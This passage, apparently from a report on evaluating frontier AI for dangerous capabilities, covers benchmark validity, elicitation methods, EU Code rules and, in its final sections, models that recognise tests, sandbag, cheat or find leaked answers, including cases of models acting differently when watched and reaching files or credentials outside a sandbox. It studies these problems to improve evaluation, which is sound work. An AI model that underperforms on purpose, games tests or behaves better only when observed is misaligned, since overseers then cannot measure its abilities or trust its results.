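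These results cover six general benchmarks that were not designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which might be relevant to cyber skills and AI research. They also left out tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, although their own survey lists OpenAI and Anthropic as using them. They aimed to show what developers publicly offer as evidence, and they acknowledge that companies also run specialised and often confidential evaluations. Caban nevertheless repeats the zeros as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", which the study did not examine.

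Researchers checked the model's labels by labelling a sample of 597 questions by hand. For capabilities, the model's agreement with the researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model assigned 76% of the capability labels that the researchers had assigned, and 78% of the capability labels it assigned matched theirs.

Those averages are almost no help in judging the rare categories. If the labeller's count of 17 weapons questions is right, a sample of 597 had only about a 5% chance of containing even one, so the researchers could not tell from this check whether the labeller recognises such questions. The zeros are uncertain for the same reason. Even if the researchers found no question on evading oversight in their sample, the full set could, at 95% confidence, contain nearly 1,000. The zeros are still believable,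 because examination questions and common-sense puzzles are unlikely to test whether a model can evade its overseers, but anyone who knew what the six benchmarks were for could have predicted them.

The labeller also applied some categories too broadly. It classed 9,502 questions as testing the ability to process images, sound and other media, though most only describe such things in text. It classed 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point out both problems and argue that real coverage is even lower than their figures indicate. For example, their summary figure for weapons risk is 3,396 questions, or 1.7% of the total, but all except 17 are included because the team linked other categories, such as lawlessness, to weapons.

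### Checking whether a test measures the ability

Counting questions by topic checks their content, but a question can be about a topic without measuring the ability its label names. BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes, supplied 96.4% of the bias questions in Bench-2-CoP. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning more closely than it tracks bias. In a typical item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly.

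Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, after dropping eight with technical problems, compared how each benchmark ranked the models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If the benchmarks measure what they are meant to, those for the same concept should rank models similarly, and those for different concepts should agree less. Cronbach and Meehl looked for the same two patterns in their anxiety example.

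Many benchmarks' labels did not match the pattern of agreement between them. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Benchmarks of refusal, unsafe-content detection and bias often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind. The scoring method also affected the rankings. In one analysis, a shared score format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

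A developer could run the same comparison on a set of questions about biological weapons. If models' ranking on that set were closer to their ranking on general science tests than to their ranking on other tests of weapons assistance, the developer would have reason to doubt the set's label. The method needs several tests of the same hazard in different formats. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on almost every test.

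Weak agreement between tests isn't always a fault. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Help with planning and help with production might also be only weakly related, in which case good tests of each could rank models quite differently.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, deals with the general-ability problem by building model size into the statistics. Bigger models do better on most tests, so a standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, tends to find one dominant "ability" that is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns's model has two parts:

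- capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder
- score on a task = sum of (loading × capability) + error specific to that task

A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model, and a loading shows how much a task depends on a capability. The separate error term accounts for quirks in a single task's wording so that they aren't mistaken for an ability. Kearns also transforms the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing and flattens near 100%.

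Kearns used results for 4,395 open models on 19 groups of reasoning and language puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The new statistical model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an earlier method based on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size and its performance.

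For a weapons test, the remainder would be of interest because it is the part of a capability that size does not explain. The method can help show whether a test measures something distinct, but not whether a model is safe, since a model that can help a novice is equally dangerous if that ability comes from its size. The method would also be hard to apply to frontier models, because outsiders often don't know how many parameters a commercial model has and far fewer than 4,395 models are near the levels of ability that concern regulators.

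Benchmark designers often provide little evidence that their tests are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.52 on the 46 papers that two people coded. The review also did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some dangerous-capability tests.

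Several of its eight recommendations apply directly to the biological example. Designers should define the phenomenon and state what they exclude, score its components separately, and sample questions that represent the whole task. They should also check whether models fail for irrelevant reasons. A convenient source of questions can bias a test unnoticed. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

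Salaudeen and colleagues decide how much of this evidence a claim needs by asking whether it is about something directly measurable or about a construct, and whether the test measures that same thing or something else. If a developer claims only that a model answers graduate-level biology questions accurately, the claim mainly needs a representative set of questions and some evidence that the result holds in other settings. The claim that the model can't give a novice expert-level assistance is about a construct, so it needs evidence that the test covers the parts of that construct, agrees with other measures of it and differs from measures of general knowledge. It also needs a theory of how assistance relates to other abilities and to observable outcomes, some of which laboratory trials can measure. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, AI evaluation still lacks an explicit theory of this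 kind.

### Making developers justify their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that regulators should not have to assume that proxy tasks are valid. They would require developers who use evaluations to argue that a model is safe to publish and justify each assumption behind the argument, and would have outside experts review the justifications. The main assumptions about an existing model are that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models require further assumptions, including that weaker warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

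In the biological example, a developer might have to state that no novice could get expert-level help from a model that fails the questions on practical problems. A reviewer could then look for a counterexample. Barnett and Thiergart think such assumptions may be defensible where the danger is people misusing a model, if evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend them for AI systems that act on their own, which might cause harm by methods that don't require the skills the proxy tasks test.

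They suggest that regulation could stop development, and certain deployments, if evaluations show a sufficiently high probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before adequate precautions exist. It could also stop them if the developer does not list and adequately justify its assumptions, so a developer could have to halt even if all its scores were low. The EU Code also requires a justification, but a signatory does not need outside experts to accept its assumptions before continuing.

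For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability", and they say that many of them cannot currently be well justified. Applied strictly, the rule would halt much frontier development whatever the tests found. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether, while the assumptions remain uncertain, developers and their customers should lose useful models or the public should face the risk.

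Imperfect proxies may still provide useful information. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a measurement too weak to support a broad claim can often support a narrower one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree that when a system succeeds at a test, the developer learns the minimum ability it must guard against. They would run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but would not let a developer use the results to argue that a system is safe.

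The reply therefore works better for high scores than for low ones, though a failure is still some evidence that a model lacks the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can give expert-level assistance. If 10% of capable models would fail the proxy task, and 80% of incapable ones would, a failure lowers that chance to about 3%. If poor questions or clumsy prompting mean that 60% of capable models would fail, a failure lowers it only to about 16%. To know which figure is closer to the truth, the evaluator would need results from models already known to have the dangerous ability.

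## Drawing out what a model can do before scoring it

Evaluators can make a failed test more informative by removing avoidable reasons for failure before they score the model. This work, called elicitation, includes writing better prompts, supplying tools and letting the model try for longer. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test recorded and the ability a capable user could get from the model.

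A score is normally a lower bound on ability, because a better set-up might always raise it. A model that breaks into 8 of 20 practice networks can break into at least those 8, and with better tools it might break into 12. The score is not a reliable lower bound if the model saw the answers in training, or if testers gave it hints that no real attacker would have.

The gap between a model's measured and actual abilities can be large. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that many techniques for improving a finished model helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used to train it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives the same range in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Newer studies measure how much individual elicitation choices add.

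### Model version and prompts

Because refusals can lower a score, evaluators prefer a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.5 representative of the one it launched and another with reduced refusals. The choice of version may matter most for the most capable models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined two open model families and found that safeguards made a bigger difference in larger models.

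Developers have reason to limit who can use a helpful-only version, because a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

A model may perform best in a setting that evaluators wouldn't expect. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests with Deep Think, its extended-reasoning mode, than without it. Testing only with Deep Think would have underestimated the model's cyber capabilities.

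Better prompts take little compute to run, but writing them takes skilled labour. A prompt might tell the model to plan before acting, or include worked examples of good answers. Evaluators then read the failures and revise the prompt. A prompt revised until it does well on twenty questions may suit only those questions, so evaluators should score it on a different set.

### Attempts, tools and scaffolds

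As with pass@5, the value of extra attempts depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

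On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, resubmission raised the solve rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The higher figure better estimates the gain for an intruder, and the lower one the gain for a novice in a laboratory. Even the lower figure overstates the novice's gain, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was right. In the no-feedback condition, solve rates fell on most tests when they counted only the first or the last submission.

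For longer tasks, evaluators put the model inside a scaffold (or harness), software that passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Building a good scaffold takes time. METR, for example, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its work on time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold alternated between reasoning and acting, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, or 14 points higher if runs spoiled by a software defect are counted as failures instead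 of excluded. Some of the difference may come from the tools, since the simplest scaffold had a different set. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only about 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but among Anthropic's models the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions.

Other comparisons found both larger and smaller effects. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software-repair tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that those two products, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, did no better with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 than METR's default scaffolds. A simple scaffold may be close to the best for some models and tasks, but an evaluator can't know this without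 trying others.

Two scaffolds can also reach similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the token. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. If a test stops after a fixed number of tokens, a model with a wasteful scaffold may run out before it succeeds, while an attacker with a more economical scaffold succeeds for the same money.

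### Compute at test time

The token budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, raised the usual budgets on some of their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, a suite of 71 tasks with five attempts each would cost around $3,500 per model, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The cost rises quickly for longer tasks.

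The largest measured effect is on the time horizon for cyber tasks. Here, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimated horizon for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure probably involves extrapolation, since AISI reported in May 2026 that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours.

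A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because an agent needs more tokens for tasks that take a person longer. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

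Extra compute doesn't help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical evaluation budgets with much larger ones, and separately measured the gain from repeated submissions. The gains below are averaged across models and given in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is on that test's own scale.

| Test | Change in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
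|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two software tests gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems, and results differed widely between models. AISI suspects that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code, and less where feedback is weak or slow. If so, a small budget would distort cyber scores more than scores on biological advice.

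Newer models generally gain more from large token budgets than older ones, which creates a problem for the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. Suppose an old model and a new one each solve 30% of a set of cyber tasks at 2 million tokens, but at 50 million the old one solves 35% and the new one 55%. A developer that compared them only at the smaller budget could conclude that the new model is no more capable. The exemption calls for "light-weight" benchmarks, which are likely to have small budgets.

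### Fine-tuning and time

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of selected examples. It can remove refusals or improve performance on a particular kind of task. It can also teach the model something new, in which case the score partly reflects what the evaluator added. A safety evaluator therefore has reason to ask whether an attacker could fine-tune the model the same way, which is most likely when the developer publishes the model's parameters or sells fine-tuning as a service.

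Outside evaluators can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal workings. A black-box evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a short answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities could find it with far fewer attempts.

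More access also gives outsiders more chances to leak or copy a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with restricted interfaces, contracts and on-site work, as other industries do.

Evaluators also need time to find and fix broken tools and rerun tests. With three weeks or less, they usually can't build new scaffolds or adapt their methods. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A longer period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model during testing, so the version tested is no longer the one it sells.

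### What the EU Code asks for

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating the model, including when the model deliberately underperforms. It lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as things to adapt. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation ability of the misuse actors in the risk scenario and the context in which they expect people to use the model. If a company plans to sell its model inside a coding assistant that can run commands, it has to test the model with equivalent tools. It must also consider the products in which people already use similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

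Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The European Commission text gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point call this a requirement, but a signatory with a good reason could defend a shorter period for a familiar test. Appendix 3.5 extends the same resources to independent external evaluators.

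These standards apply to the full assessment before release. The lighter tests that signatories run during development need not meet them, but the results help decide whether to assess the model more deeply at that stage.

To show that it had matched the misuse actors, a signatory would first have to say who they are and what money, skill, tools and time they have. AISI's protocol distinguishes between attackers in similar ways. Money is the easiest to check. If the scenario involves a criminal group with $10,000 to spend, and a run of 50 million tokens costs about $10, a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens doesn't match the group's resources. Skill is much harder to check because nobody has a reliable measure of how well criminals prompt models. A company would therefore probably argue that its own engineers are better, but they may be better than any one criminal without being better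 than the best among thousands.

Company documents rarely get this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 75% on how well it justified its elicitation effort relative to that of potential attackers. The framework tied elicitation effort to attackers' resources and named techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups. But it didn't explain what resources it assumed attackers had or how much compute it would use for fine-tuning, and a regulator would need both to check whether the elicitation matched what attackers could do.

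It is easier to show that a signatory fell short. If an outside team with a modest budget gets a much higher score from the same model soon after release, using techniques that were public at the time, the signatory will struggle to claim that it met the standard. The same result from a technique invented a year later would be much weaker evidence of what the signatory should have done.

### What developers disclose

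In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done some, but outsiders could not tell.

The other three gave varying amounts of detail. Anthropic reported which techniques it used in which kinds of test. In weapons evaluations, for example, it said it had used helpful-only model versions and revised its prompts after studying failures. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per task in cyber tests and said it had used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and prompting "where relevant", without specifying which tests. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, and compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours in its machine-learning research tests.

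The Institute's 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, shows some improvement. Meta described the agent and the tools it used to test its Muse Spark model on cyber tasks. But the only cyber testing method the index records for xAI's Grok 4.1 is comparison with other models.

More disclosure can also reveal a weak set-up. Anthropic ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7 with extended thinking off and effort at its default setting, though the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. Anthropic reused the tests from its stronger Mythos model to compare the two. That comparison requires the same settings for both models, but finding a model's upper limit may require settings tailored to it.

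Outside evaluators may also depend on the developer's claims. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on METR's own tests and partly on OpenAI's assertions, including some about elicitation. An error in OpenAI's elicitation could therefore carry over into METR's assessment.

### Deciding when to stop

No test shows that elicitation is complete. A team that has tried forty prompts can't rule out that the forty-first would work, so evaluators need some other reason to stop.

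One approach is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget and treated growth as weak if it was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 40.0% with 5 million tokens and 40.2% with 10 million, its score is rising by about 0.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the curve has nearly flattened. If it scores 41% with 10 million, the slope is 3.3 points and the test has stopped too early. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on longer simulated attacks, and expected it to do better with more.

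If a model's score stops rising as its token budget grows, that shows only that more tokens don't help with that set-up. Scores on HealthBench flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens, yet repeated submissions added 14.2 points. An evaluator who allowed one submission and varied only the token budget could have missed that gain.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the attacker is a thief seeking profit. A hostile government that needs to break into one particular network might pay many times more.

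Several teams could also work on the same model independently, with a reward for the highest score. If their best results are close together, large hidden gains are less likely, though teams that rely on the same published techniques may all miss the same thing. Attackers also have the advantage of greater numbers. If four equally skilled teams have each produced a score, a fifth has a one-in-five chance of beating them all. With 96 equally skilled attackers after release, the chance that at least one beats all four teams is 96%, although the calculation doesn't show by how much.

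Evaluators can also leave a margin for improvements after release, when users build better scaffolds and tokens become cheaper. The pattern on AISI's cyber tasks gives a rough way to estimate the effect of price. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks with 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the token budget has added 3 points. If the token price falls to an eighth, an attacker can buy 400 million tokens for the same money. That is three more doublings, so the expected score is 29%. The estimate will be too high if further doublings add fewer points, and too low if someone builds a much better scaffold.

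## Models that recognise tests, underperform or cheat

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets raise a score only if the model uses them to do the task. A model may instead recognise the task as a test and change its behaviour, perform below its ability, or get credit without doing the task.

Human test-takers also recognise tests, underperform and cheat, and Messick's term "construct-irrelevant variance" covers these behaviours. An examiner can usually guess a person's motive, since a pupil wants a high mark and someone claiming compensation for a brain injury may want a low one. Training may have pushed a model towards a high score, a low score or neither, and the score alone doesn't show which.

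Kane's method of writing out each assumption behind a score suggests adding two for models. Reading a low score as inability assumes that the model tried, and reading a high score as ability assumes that it did the task as set. Evaluators need evidence for both. Unlike examiners of people, they can rerun identical copies of a model under different conditions and sometimes inspect its internal workings.

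### How each effect biases a pass

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data, or when a model with web access can find them during the test.

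| Effect | Bias in the score | Consequence for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | None by itself; either direction if the model changes its behaviour | Depends on the change |
| Sandbagging | Too low | False pass |
| Cheating | Too high if evaluators count it as success; possibly too low if they count it as failure | False alarm or false pass |
| Contamination | Too high | False alarm; a pass becomes more credible |

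Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a 100-question test, but 30 questions leaked and it recalls all their answers. It would score about 58, which would trigger a false alarm if the cut-off were 50.

Contamination can also cause a false pass when the cut-off is another model's score, as it is under the EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. If the contaminated model is the reference, a new model that scores 55 without leaked answers appears slightly less capable than the reference, though it is considerably more capable.

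Finding leaked answers can have only a small effect on a model's score. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's own account, reports 11 cases in which the model's answers came from benchmark materials on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research problems. Most came from ordinary leaks in papers and blog posts, but in two runs the model inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one and recovered the answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

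### Finding out whether a model recognises a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks that a task looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess another frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) because the remarks were frequent enough to make the results unreliable.

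Transcripts give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time.

Evaluators can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

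The wording of the question affects how often a model labels transcripts as tests. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 60% of transcripts from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as tests when asked one question and at least 95% when asked another. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking about testing can also prompt a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly.

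### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A more useful check compares a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) does this for six models at OpenAI. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task, and the real-use cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

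The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the prompt, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score, but stating the right or the wrong purpose moved the score substantially up or down.

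The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and it measured how models behave, not the most they can do. The same confusion could still affect a capability test. A model may decline to answer a question about laboratory technique because it mistakes the question for a test of whether it will refuse, and its score would then be too low.

Evaluators often can't check dangerous-capability scores against real cases, since they can't look up how well a model has helped people make weapons. They can, however, make the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI has a new model continue anonymised conversations with an earlier one. But inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and the next generation of models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous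 one.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity as the model processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness increased with size. A successful probe shows only that the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of text, and this difference may have no effect on its answers.

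Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal pattern associated with testing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing some such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced its remarks about tests and increased its misbehaviour. Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6 and found moderate increases in misbehaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Ordinary tests had probably made both models look somewhat better behaved than they were. Suppressing a pattern could also disturb something unrelated to awareness, though the smaller effects of random changes make that explanation less likely. Outside evaluators would need white-box access to repeat such experiments.

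Test awareness seems to be increasing. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Both more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The 5.2 models also behaved better in some tests. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages don't show whether the newer model improved or recognised more of the scenarios as tests.

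A small experiment gives some reason to suspect that models recognise tests. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single scenario designed to tempt models to cheat, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

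Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models, which reports their tests, includes a measure of how often awareness of being tested affects behaviour. A judge model scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, readers can't correct the test results for it.

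### Detecting sandbagging

Psychologists who assess injury claims use multiple-choice tests to detect faked failure. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a guesser, so a person who scores far below that must know enough to avoid the right answers. With 100 two-choice questions, a guesser has only about a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests this method on small language models told to underperform. The models did not systematically avoid the right answers, so the method would not have flagged them.

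AISI and its collaborators ran a more demanding exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team, which didn't know which models those were, had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging the other three. Flipping a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

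The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time it found the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

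That ambiguity matters more to someone accusing a model of sandbagging than to someone measuring its ability. An evaluator who only wants an accurate score can train every model on a few demonstrations before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply correct examples. People could not, for example, demonstrate a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

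The exercise can't show how often real models sandbag, because the researchers trained theirs to do it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models like theirs may respond unusually well to training, so a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to might be harder to correct. Sandbagging could also arise by accident, for instance when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only hides it.

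### Cheating and METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, while AISI's similar horizon for cyber tasks uses an 80% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of its success rate against human completion time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

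In June 2026 METR reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimate of the model's capability depended on how it scored the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
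| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a company's framework had set a cut-off at 50 hours, the model would have stayed below it under the standard method and reached it under the other two.

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Without cheating, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of those five, so its true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Excluding the five gives 40%, but this assumes they were no harder or easier for the model than the rest.

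METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. The highest was far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the standard method depends on detecting cheating, since an undetected cheating run counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

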